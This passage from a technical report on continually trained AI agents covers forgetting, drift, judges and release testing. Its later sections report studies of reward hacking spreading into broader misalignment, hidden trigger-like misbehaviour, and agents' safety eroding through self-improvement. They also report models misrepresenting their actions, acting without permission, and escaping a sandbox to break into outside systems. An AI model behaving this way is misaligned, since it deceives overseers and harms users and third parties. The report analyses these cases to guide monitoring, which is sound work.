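forgetting = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [ max M(j,k) − M(K,k) ],

where the sum covers every group except the last, and the maximum covers the checkpoints from j = k onwards. The formula gives the average fall from each group's best score to its final score. A second formula gives the average success rate on groups the agent hasn't trained on yet:

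forward transfer = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ M(j,k), summed over all pairs with j < k.

An invented example with three groups shows how both work.

| Checkpoint | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After group 1 | 60 | 40 | 38 |
| After group 2 | 70 | 50 | 45 |
| After group 3 | 64 | 55 | 58 |

Group 1 peaks at 70 and ends at 64, a loss of 6 points. Group 2 rises from 50 to 55 and loses nothing, so average forgetting is (6 + 0)/2 = 3 points. Forward transfer is (40 + 38 + 45)/3 = 41.

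In CLaaS, forgetting was 4.2 points (± 1.2) with SDPO, 5.4 (± 1.2) with PPO, 8.3 (± 2.5) with REINFORCE++ and 8.9 (± 1.8) with in-context adaptation. The in-context agent's weights never changed, but it could still forget because the software dropped the oldest feedback when the prompt reached its limit of 20,000 tokens. Given the error ranges, SDPO and PPO clearly forgot less than in-context adaptation, but the other differences are uncertain.

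The formula also exaggerates forgetting when scores are noisy, because it compares the final score with the highest one. With five groups and an independent random error of 5 points in every score, an agent that never changed would still show about 4.5 points of forgetting. An error of that size is plausible with 20 scenarios per group, so SDPO may have forgotten very little.

All 100 scenarios test whether the agent follows its rules under attack, so the results measure forgetting of earlier scenarios of that kind, not loss of general ability. An agent that had lost the ability to write SQL could still show no forgetting on this measure. *TSRL* (2026) defines forgetting as the current model's performance on a chosen set of earlier tasks minus the original model's. This can include a loss of SQL ability if the operator puts SQL tests in the set. If the original model passed 80% of those tests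 and the current model passes 74%, the result is −6 percentage points.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and writing code. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Since forgetting depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared ones that had learned the new task equally well. Earlier abilities stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

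The explanation depends on most tasks having several good answers. Suppose a model answers a request in style A 40% of the time and in style B 10% of the time, both correctly, and is wrong the other 50%. Reinforcement learning can make the model always right by doubling the probability of each correct style, to 80% and 20%. The KL divergence from the old policy is then ln 2, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a policy that is never wrong. If supervised training uses only examples in style B, it pushes the model towards using B every time, which would give a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. Both policies would always be right on this request, but the second would be much further from the original model.

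Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one if the reward is simply success or failure and the set of possible policies has a certain mathematical shape. The set of policies a neural network can represent doesn't generally have that shape, so the proof explains why training tends to stay close to the starting policy but doesn't guarantee that it will.

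The researchers also tested the idea on a small network that could recognise digits and items of clothing. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even digit counted as a correct label for a 4. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far its weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

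In the same small network, supervised fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose correct labels that minimized the divergence. On the chemistry task, a language model trained only on its own correct answers, without penalties for wrong ones, kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO. These results suggest that reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it trains on answers sampled from the current policy, which keeps the model's outputs close to what they were.

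### Does the explanation hold in deployment?

A live loop differs from these experiments in its rewards, the age of its data and the length of training. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers. If a judge has a consistent bias, reinforcement learning tends towards the policy nearest the starting model that the judge scores highly, which may be far from the nearest correct policy. Random errors in the judge's scores cancel on average, but they still move the weights. If each update adds an independent random step, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of updates, so 10,000 updates move the weights ten times as far as 100. These effects are inferred from how the training works, not from measurements of how judges affect forgetting.

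Shenfeld and colleagues did not study methods that keep learning from older rollouts. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested whether fresh data matters in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher. Training on the student's own fresh outputs did not consistently protect against forgetting. At the same learning rate, training on off-policy outputs caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison, and the learning rate affected forgetting much more than the choice of data did. Distillation doesn't use rewards, so the result doesn't show what happens when a judge's scores are out of date, but it casts doubt on the idea that fresh data is enough to prevent forgetting.

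Results on longer sequences of tasks are mixed. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, in turn on medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the paper's own remedy for forgetting.

| Training method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy on the same tasks at the end | Average on 11 other benchmarks |
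|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 59.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but scores still fell by 11 to 14 points on the tasks the model had learned and by 6 to 9 on the other benchmarks. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies understated forgetting because they used narrow tasks or old datasets that the model may have seen before. Their own tasks come from datasets released between May and October 2025.

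Wang, Zhao and colleagues found better retention with GRPO. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, and afterwards it beat the original model in every category they tested. With SDPO, the model learned mathematics and science faster but forgot much more. When the teacher was fixed, the model's mathematics score was 56.4% after the first stage and 34.4% after the last, barely above the original model's 32.7%. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after each update, the model collapsed after the third stage.

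SDPO trains on the model's own answers, but its teacher is given feedback or a solution, which may bias it towards one style. If the solution in the earlier example uses style B, the teacher pushes the student towards B, although A is equally correct and already more common. The student ends up with a KL divergence of 2.30 instead of 0.69. Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that SDPO's target is always at least as far from the original policy as the closest policy with the same success rate, and usually further.

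SDPO forgot least in CLaaS but most in this study, probably because CLaaS used only one kind of task. The feedback in CLaaS repeatedly trained the agent to put its rules ahead of the user's requests, so specialising in this also helped with earlier scenarios. CLaaS also used a teacher that changed more slowly, at 1% per update. A personal agent with one narrow job may therefore get SDPO's speed without much visible forgetting, whereas a general coding agent has more abilities it could lose.

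None of this shows what happens after thousands of live updates. The mathematics stage in *Denser ≠ Better* has checkpoints only up to step 50, while CLaaS could make 1,000 updates in under three hours if it had enough data.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | How it limits forgetting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Keeps old tasks in the training batches | Extra training and stored data |
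| KL penalty | Pulls the model's outputs towards a reference model | A reference model to run, and slower learning |
| LoRA adapter | Changes few numbers and leaves the base model intact | May learn less |
| Self-distillation | Trains towards a teacher based on the model itself | Running the teacher on every answer |
| Merging weights | Averages new weights with old ones | Loses part of what the model learned |

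**Rehearsal** adds the missing feedback directly, as with SQL in the first example. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated agents on four parking tasks, one after another. Agents trained with SAC, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, kept their skill at earlier tasks as long as the buffer held enough samples from those tasks. Agents trained with PPO showed signs of forgetting after the task changed.

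CLaaS's buffer is too short-lived for rehearsing old tasks, since its rollouts expire within minutes during continuous training. An operator would need to store old tasks separately. If these made up a fifth of every batch, the trainer would have to process 25% more data to learn from the same number of live rollouts. The current policy could answer the old prompts again, which avoids stale rollouts but requires new scores. Storing users' prompts for months also creates a privacy problem. Fallah and colleagues cite work in which the model generates its own rehearsal data instead.

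**A KL penalty** normally applies only to current requests. In the Python example, it would limit changes in the agent's Python answers but not register a change in its SQL. Luo and colleagues show that what limits forgetting is the divergence on the old task:

loss in average reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2).

Here, B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the old policy's answers to the old task. If B = 1, H = 500 and D = 0.00004, the average reward on the old task can fall by at most 0.1. If D rises to 0.004, the limit is 1, which is the full range of the reward, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. An operator would need prompts from the old task to measure D.

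This seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, where divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well. But Shenfeld and colleagues compared different ways of learning the same task, while Luo and colleagues moved between very different tasks. Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting well only when the old and new tasks are similar. In their experiments, an ordinary KL penalty made GRPO learn new tasks less well at every model size. The penalty raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% in the four-billion-parameter model, but did not help consistently across sizes.

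CPO is a remedy for forgetting that needs no old data. After each task, it finds the weights that moved most and adds them to a protected set. Training on later tasks then penalises any change to those weights. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, with a final accuracy of 56.2% compared with CPO's 67.3%. But CPO needs a clear boundary between tasks. Live requests arrive mixed together, so an operator would have to choose an arbitrary boundary, such as the end of each week.

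A LoRA adapter protects the base model, but later tasks can still overwrite what the adapter learned earlier. Fallah and colleagues cite research that found LoRA learns less and forgets less than training all the weights. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found little forgetting when it combined on-policy reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and LoRA. Removing any one of the three caused catastrophic forgetting.

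Self-distillation needs a teacher that changes slowly, but one that never changes becomes outdated. Wang, Zhao and colleagues updated the teacher every 10 steps and froze it in between. In mathematics training, this method averaged 71.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 65.3% when the teacher moved at an equivalent rate after every step. They didn't report whether it prevents collapse over several domains. Given SDPO's losses in their longer test, self-distillation is a poor choice as the only protection.

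**Merging weights** at 50% sets each weight to the midpoint between its old and new values, so a weight that had gone from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.50. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues did this to the model they had trained on mathematics, its score on the graduate science questions recovered from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%. A second version kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each table of weights. It raised the logic score from 74.5% to 79.4% but lowered the competition mathematics score from 56.4% to 50.2%.

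Merging takes little compute, but it could erase useful learning if an operator kept merging with the original release. Each merge at 50% halves all earlier changes, so only about 6% of a change would remain after four merges unless training reinforced it. Merging with the previous checkpoint avoids this but shrinks only the latest update. Lowering the learning rate also makes updates smaller. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, a lower learning rate prevented most forgetting with little loss of accuracy on the new task for one of the two distillation losses tested.

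For a live agent, a low learning rate and an adapter are sensible defaults because they add little overhead. But neither gives the trainer any information about abilities that users aren't exercising, so rehearsal is worth the extra overhead for any ability the operator needs to keep.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This differs from forgetting because the network may still perform its old tasks well. An agent with this problem might need 200 complaints to learn a preference it could once have learned from 50.

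Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models get worse at learning as training continues. Their models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model to predict text in eight languages, one after another, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded it. Many models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, probably because the other languages helped, but every model eventually started to get worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest models and after the seventh in an 83-million-parameter model.

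The researchers fitted a formula for when it begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of training blocks, each of five billion tokens. Doubling the model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a start after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation from much smaller models, although it is consistent with an earlier study that found billion-parameter models harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

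Three smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. As training went on, many models developed larger weights and more nearly inactive units. In one layer of a 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units became nearly inactive. But none of the measures Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked matched the decline in plasticity in every model.

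Possible remedies include penalising large weights more heavily, resetting inactive units and adding random noise to the weights. Resets and noise could damage old abilities, so an operator would also have to check for forgetting. An operator using a LoRA adapter could instead start a new one, but would lose everything the old one had learned.

It is unclear how soon this would affect a deployed agent. The experiments trained all of a model's weights to predict text, so the token counts may not apply to an adapter that learns from rewards. An operator could run the same kind of test by periodically training a copy of the agent on a fixed, unfamiliar task and counting the updates it needs to learn it. If that number keeps rising, the agent is losing plasticity, even if its scores on familiar work remain high.

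## How does behaviour drift over many updates?

An agent's average score can rise over hundreds of updates because users bring easier tasks, the judge gives higher scores for the same work, or the policy does better work. An operator can separate these causes if it has kept the original policy and judge. For example, if the average score rose from 0.60 in January to 0.75 in June, the operator can replace January's tasks, judge and policy with June's one at a time and measure how much the score changes at each step.

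| Tasks | Judge | Policy | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 0.60 | |
| June | January | January | 0.65 | +0.05 from easier tasks |
| June | June | January | 0.73 | +0.08 from a more generous judge |
| June | June | June | 0.75 | +0.02 from the policy |

The policy accounts for only 0.02 of the rise, though the split depends partly on the order of the replacements. The January policy never answered June's users, so a judge that relies on users' reactions would need simulated users to score it.

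The judge's standard can change even if its weights don't, for instance when a developer rewrites its instructions. A steady average score can also hide a large change in behaviour, such as Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. That drift occurred in deployment, but most of the other evidence comes from simulations and benchmarks.

### How small changes add up

For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately

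KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd,

where d is the list of changes to the weights and F is a table of numbers that measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to those changes. This is a local quadratic approximation, which means that doubling the change quadruples the divergence.

Suppose each update produces a divergence of 0.001 from the model before it. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move. After 100 equal updates in the same direction, the weights have moved 100 times as far as after one, so the divergence from the original model is about 100² × 0.001 = 10. If the updates go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the weights typically end up only √100 = 10 times as far away as after one update, which gives a divergence of about 10² × 0.001 = 0.1.

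Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of editing a file without opening it. One update of this size moves the chance to about 52%. After 100 updates in random directions it will typically be near 29% or 71%, and after 100 updates towards editing without opening it will be above 99.9%. The approximation fails for such a large change, since the true divergence for this single choice can't exceed 0.69. A long answer involves many choices, so its divergence can reach 10, but the formula is only a rough guide at that size.

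Real updates usually combine noise and a consistent push. In the middle column of this table, the push accounts for 1% of each update's divergence, and noise accounts for the rest.

| Updates | All random | 1% in one direction | All in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 | 1,000 |

An operator would struggle to see the 1% push in any one update, yet it produces half of the divergence after 100 updates and about 90% after 1,000. The push could come from a judge's slight bias toward long answers or from a preference that users really have, so an operator can't tell drift from learning by the divergence alone. At four or five releases a day, Composer would reach 100 releases in 20 to 25 days. CLaaS can make 100 updates in under 20 minutes.

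### Why a limit on each update is not enough

Suppose an operator rejects any update whose divergence from the previous checkpoint is above 0.001. Every case in the table passes this test, including the last column, because the test compares each new checkpoint only with the previous one, which has already drifted.

A KL penalty has the same weakness if its reference model keeps changing. Suppose the judge gives long answers 0.05 more than short ones on average, and the penalty has a coefficient β of 0.1. Training then settles where

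odds of a long answer = reference model's odds × e^(0.05/β).

If the reference model writes long answers half the time, the trained model will write them 62% of the time and stay there as long as the reference is fixed. If the operator instead makes each new checkpoint the next reference, every round multiplies the odds of a long answer by the same factor. After ten rounds the model writes long answers 99% of the time, although each checkpoint's divergence from the previous one is at most about 0.03. A fixed reference helps only if the penalty is strong enough, since with β = 0.01 the model reaches 99% even with a fixed reference.

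OpenClaw-RL lists no KL coefficient for its personal agents, and the loss it publishes for them has no term that pulls the model back towards its starting point.

### When the judge changes with the policy

In OpenClaw-RL's personal-agent experiment, the judge and the policy start as the same model. In the pseudocode, new weights go only to the program that answers users, so the judge probably keeps its original weights, though the paper doesn't state this. If so, the two would start with the same blind spots and become less alike as the policy learns.

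A *frozen judge* applies the same standard throughout training, so a rise in its scores can't come from growing leniency. But its errors also stay the same, and they can push the policy in one direction for as long as training continues. Ye and Benton's policies over-optimised against frozen copies of themselves in this way.

An operator could instead update the judge along with the policy. In *self-rewarding* training, the latest policy grades its own answers, and the updated model becomes the next judge. As the model gets better at a task, it may also get better at recognising good answers. But the judge's biases may also change as the policy changes. Suppose the judge gives long answers a bonus of 0.05, and training on long answers increases that bonus by 10% each round. After ten rounds the bonus is 0.13. The average score could rise throughout, partly because the judge now gives higher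 scores to the kind of answer the policy already writes.

Wang and colleagues report that reward signals from RLAnything, an earlier system that some of them built, worked better than human-labelled supervision. RLAnything trains the policy and its reward model together, but it also uses outcome rewards on tasks such as coding and text games, which give training a reference point outside the two models. Ye and Benton's updated judges also had an outside reference point, because an expert provided fresh grades. A personal agent that grades its own conversations has only the user's replies for this purpose.

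An *independent judge* comes from a different model and doesn't change with the policy. It should share fewer of the policy's errors, although leading models still make many of the same mistakes. OpenClaw-RL tested a larger judge, but that judge came from the same Qwen3 family as the policy, so the result is only weak evidence about independence. None of these experiments compares all three arrangements over a long run. For now, a frozen judge is easier to monitor, and an operator who updates it should use evidence from outside the loop.

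### Can an agent lose its safety training?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Their main example of weight updates was Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and then solves them. The rewards come from running the code, so a language-model judge can't have caused any harm. They compared four models with 7 or 14 billion parameters before and after this training.

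All four models became less safe on three tests of harmful requests, by between 2.7 and 11.6 percentage points. The two models built for coding also refused far fewer requests to write malicious software. After training, one model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, and the other's fell from 32.5% to 5.0%. When the researchers repeated the training for two of the models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

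Shao and colleagues say that this happened even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful, probably because solving a coding task always earned a reward and refusing one never did, so nothing in training reinforced refusals. Live coding work has the same imbalance, because few users request malware and then give positive feedback when the agent refuses. Before any of this training, the models already gave unsafe answers to roughly a third of the requests in one test, so a product with stronger safety training might degrade less.

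A second experiment used SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on tasks based on its recent failures. After training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%. On phishing websites the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Of the ten categories, the agent became safer only in the one involving CAPTCHA tests.

### Changes in memory and tools

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from past tasks, after it had run for three rounds on ordinary software problems. They also tested AFlow, which rearranges the steps an agent follows and keeps the arrangement that performs best.

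| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion parameters) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The remedy for the weights was a short period of safety training. SE-Agent was told to treat memories as references and decide independently, and AFlow was told to consider safety when combining several answers. None of the three remedies brought the agent back to its earlier level of safety.

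The changes also happen at different speeds. In a simulation of a customer-service agent that learned from stored conversations, safety held steady for about 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. Between those points, the agent received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was a single run, but it shows why the distinction between memory and weights matters to an operator, who can find and delete the stored record of that refund but would have no equivalent record to delete if the agent had learned through weight updates.

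Tools that an agent writes for itself are another hazard. In 25 test cases built around known security flaws, eight leading models created or reused tools unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. This figure has no earlier baseline for comparison, so it shows the danger of reusing tools but not whether behaviour drifted.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how a misleading history can undo a habit learned in training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking to solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, giving it a bonus whenever it used the tool. They then kept the weights fixed and, over five rounds, showed the agent more and more of its own results on simple problems before it attempted hard ones.

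In this simulation, the penalty for using the tool was 0.5 points larger than for reasoning directly. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using on a simple problem only if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points, while a gain of 10 was enough on a hard one. The agent correctly learned from its history on simple problems that skipping the tool gave higher scores, but it applied this lesson to the hard problems too. Its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the model without the extra training fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%, and ended higher.

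Han and colleagues found a similar effect in groups of eight agents that could earn more by colluding. Training reduced collusion at first, but collusion rose again when agents saw that it had worked for others. When collusion needed six or more agents to succeed, early failures discouraged further attempts.

These results aren't evidence about weight updates, but drift caused by an agent's history can combine with drift caused by training. If a misleading history leads an agent to stop using a tool, its rollouts will contain few examples of tool use for the trainer to reinforce. Deleting the history later won't undo any updates made in the meantime.

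### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also start to misbehave elsewhere, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the original demonstration, a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that reward hacking during reinforcement learning also led to wider misalignment.

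*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies from the Anthropic study. One was to train the model further on human preferences, but it still misbehaved in some contexts. The other was *inoculation prompting*, which says in the training prompt that the hack is allowed. The idea is that the model isn't learning to disobey if it has permission to exploit the test. Anthropic has used this method in its production training.

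*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main effect with an open-source setup, using four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking increased wider misalignment, while inoculation prompting and making the training environment harder to exploit both reduced it. The paper also reports training the model on invented documents to give it a belief meant to have the same protective effect. Tests suggested that the model had acquired the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned.

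Dubiński and colleagues warn that such remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers as Python code. Training on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples left a similar weakness. Inoculation prompts could also become triggers, as could harmless prompts with similar wording. The effect weakened but persisted when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

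These were small supervised experiments, not reinforcement learning on live work. But a deployed coding agent also learns from a few successful exploits mixed with a lot of good work, and its everyday prompts look like the context where it learned the exploits. A safety test of ordinary chat questions could therefore miss the misbehaviour users are most likely to meet.

A few exploits in the training data may be enough to start drift. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a test environment that records both whether a model's program passes the tests and whether its mathematics is correct. Models learned to reward hack when only 1% of their supervised training examples contained it. The behaviour reappeared during later reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task. An operator who trains an agent's successor on the agent's highest-scoring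 rollouts could pass on an exploit this way, even after fixing the reward that first encouraged it.

Inoculation prompting is hard to use on live work. If an operator tells an agent working for a customer that cheating is allowed, the agent might cheat the customer. The trainer could instead add that statement to the prompt after the rollout, but the data would no longer be strictly on-policy, because the rollout was produced under a different prompt. Closing the loophole and discarding the affected rollouts avoids both problems, but only for exploits the operator has found.

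### A reward that nobody designed

A company can reinforce behaviour without a judge if it trains each new model on outputs that people chose to keep. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) points out that this already happens. GPT-3.5's training data included web text that users had generated with GPT-3 and decided to publish.

Corrêa and colleagues argue that keeping an output amounts to giving it a reward of 1, and discarding it a reward of 0. Discarded outputs then contribute nothing to the basic reinforcement-learning update. Supervised training on the kept outputs sums the same gradients, ∇log π, but divides by the number kept instead of the total. If users keep 200 of 1,000 outputs, the reinforcement-learning update is 0.2 times the supervised one and points in the same direction. They show that the equivalence still holds when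 the data include outputs from older models, if each output is weighted to correct for which model produced it.

One experiment simulated deployment with Qwen3 4B on three kinds of planning puzzle, with 1,000 tasks of each kind. A program stood in for the users and kept only valid plans, choosing the shortest if a task had several. Each generation of the model trained on the plans kept so far and then tried all the tasks again. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in Blocksworld, where the model rearranges stacks of blocks, by 401% in a puzzle about Mars rovers, and by 196% in Sokoban.

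In Blocksworld, the original model solved 52 tasks and the final model solved 154. Without the selection, the model reached only 79, although it trained on 4,017 records instead of 356. The final model also found plans of up to about 35 steps, while the original rarely got past 20. Each generation faced the same tasks, so the model may have remembered some solutions, but not solutions to tasks that no earlier generation had solved.

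The program rewarded valid plans, but real users keep outputs for many reasons. Suppose users keep 60% of a model's agreeable answers and 40% of its candid ones, and each new model reproduces the mixture they kept. The odds of an agreeable answer then grow by a factor of 1.5 with each generation. A model that starts with equal shares will give agreeable answers 88% of the time after five generations, even though nobody wrote a reward for agreement.

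Corrêa and colleagues warn that a hidden reward of this kind could work against a model's safety training, but their experiment included no safety tests. An operator could compare the outputs that users kept with the ones they discarded to learn what the hidden reward favours. A company that collects its training data from the web can't make this comparison, because it sees only the outputs that people kept.

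## How can a model that keeps changing be tested and rolled back?

Testers usually have days or weeks with a fixed model before its release. When a new version goes out every five hours, people can't examine each one closely, so they have to rely on automatic tests for most decisions. Of the four live loops described earlier, only Composer's includes a test before release, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor would withdraw a bad version. OpenAI has written more about catching and reversing bad training, but its accounts are about models it releases one at a time.

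### A release procedure

An operator could take each new checkpoint through these seven steps:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Save the new weights as a candidate, apart from the version in use | Corrupted files and garbled output | Any fault that leaves the model running normally |
| Run fixed tests of ability and safety | Known failures and the loss of tested abilities | Failures that nobody has thought of |
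| Have an independent judge compare the candidate with the old version | Tricks that work only on the training judge | Errors that most judges share |
| Have people read a sample of rollouts | Odd behaviour that no test covers | Rare faults, and faults that show only in totals |
| Give the candidate to a small share of users | Failures with real tools and requests | Late harm, and bad answers that users like |
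| Monitor the version after full release | Dangerous actions and sudden changes | Slow changes, unless the comparison goes back far enough |
| Restore an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong | Further harm from the faulty weights | Harm already done |

Fixed tests take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. Tests caught a serious regression in GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI cancelled its release, which had been planned for 2026. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want of it. The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

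Tests like these can only find failures that someone has anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways once employees started using it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into tests, and restored limited access after further changes. It found that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and it recommends that tests match the mix and length of real tasks. For a live agent, this means adding test items as users' work changes and keeping the old items so scores stay comparable.

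The independent judge should come from a different model family, and the trainer should never use its scores. If the training judge rates the candidate's answers above the old version's on 60% of requests, but the independent judge does so on only 48%, the candidate has probably learned to raise the training judge's scores without giving better answers.

People who read 200 randomly chosen rollouts have an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of rollouts, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. They could also miss a problem like Composer's unnecessary questions, each of which looked reasonable on its own.

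Limited exposure works best with many users. Suppose 10% of follow-up messages express dissatisfaction and a new version raises this to 10.3%, a relative change about as large as the improvement Cursor reported for Composer. The operator would need about 160,000 follow-ups from the users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Cursor may collect that many quickly, but a company with a hundred users who each send eight a day would need more than a year.

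Monitoring can allow people to respond to a dangerous action much sooner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Responders are expected to pause the activity after a likely violation of a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used by the activity it covers.

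Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two checks of this system. In September 2026, a model in training used a network fault to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed records of an earlier incident through the monitors. In that incident, its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring. Neither case tests whether such monitors would notice a slow increase in flattery.

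### How many test items does an operator need?

Suppose an agent passes 90% of test items, and the operator wants to know if a new checkpoint passes only 89%. If each version gets its own random set of items, the number needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700.

The 0.01 is the difference to detect, and the second bracket measures the random variation in the two scores. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, counting both false rises and false falls. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 0.01.

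The formula assumes that the items are independent, but tasks from the same code repository tend to succeed or fail together. If each repository supplies ten tasks and the correlation between them is 0.2, the operator needs 2.8 times as many items, or about 41,000.

Testing both versions on the same items usually reduces the number of items needed, because only those on which their results differ affect the comparison. The table shows how many the operator needs to detect the same one-point fall.

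| Items only the old version passes | Items only the new version passes | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,350 |
| 5.5% | 4.5% | 7,800 |
| 9.9% | 8.9% | 14,700 |

The last row shows the case where the two versions' results on an item are unrelated, so pairing has no benefit. Successive checkpoints are usually very similar, so their results should agree far more often. But a model whose output is partly random can pass an item once and fail it the next time with the same weights. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces this noise.

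Some safety failures are so rare that even a test with thousands of items may not trigger one. If an agent passes all 3,000 items in a safety test, the operator can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests.

### Small losses and false alarms

With 14,700 items per version, the unpaired test would flag a 0.2-point loss about 9% of the time, hardly more than its 5% false-alarm rate. Fifty such losses add up to 10 points, and at Composer's fastest pace, 50 versions take just over ten days. If an operator compares each version only with the previous one, an agent could therefore fall from 90% to 80% without any comparison showing a convincing drop. If the operator compares each version with a fixed baseline instead, the measured loss reaches one point after five versions, or about a day, and the same test then has an 80% chance of detecting it.

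The operator still needs to compare each update with the previous version. If an agent has gained five points over the baseline and then loses two in one update, it still scores three points above the baseline, so comparing it only with the baseline would miss the drop.

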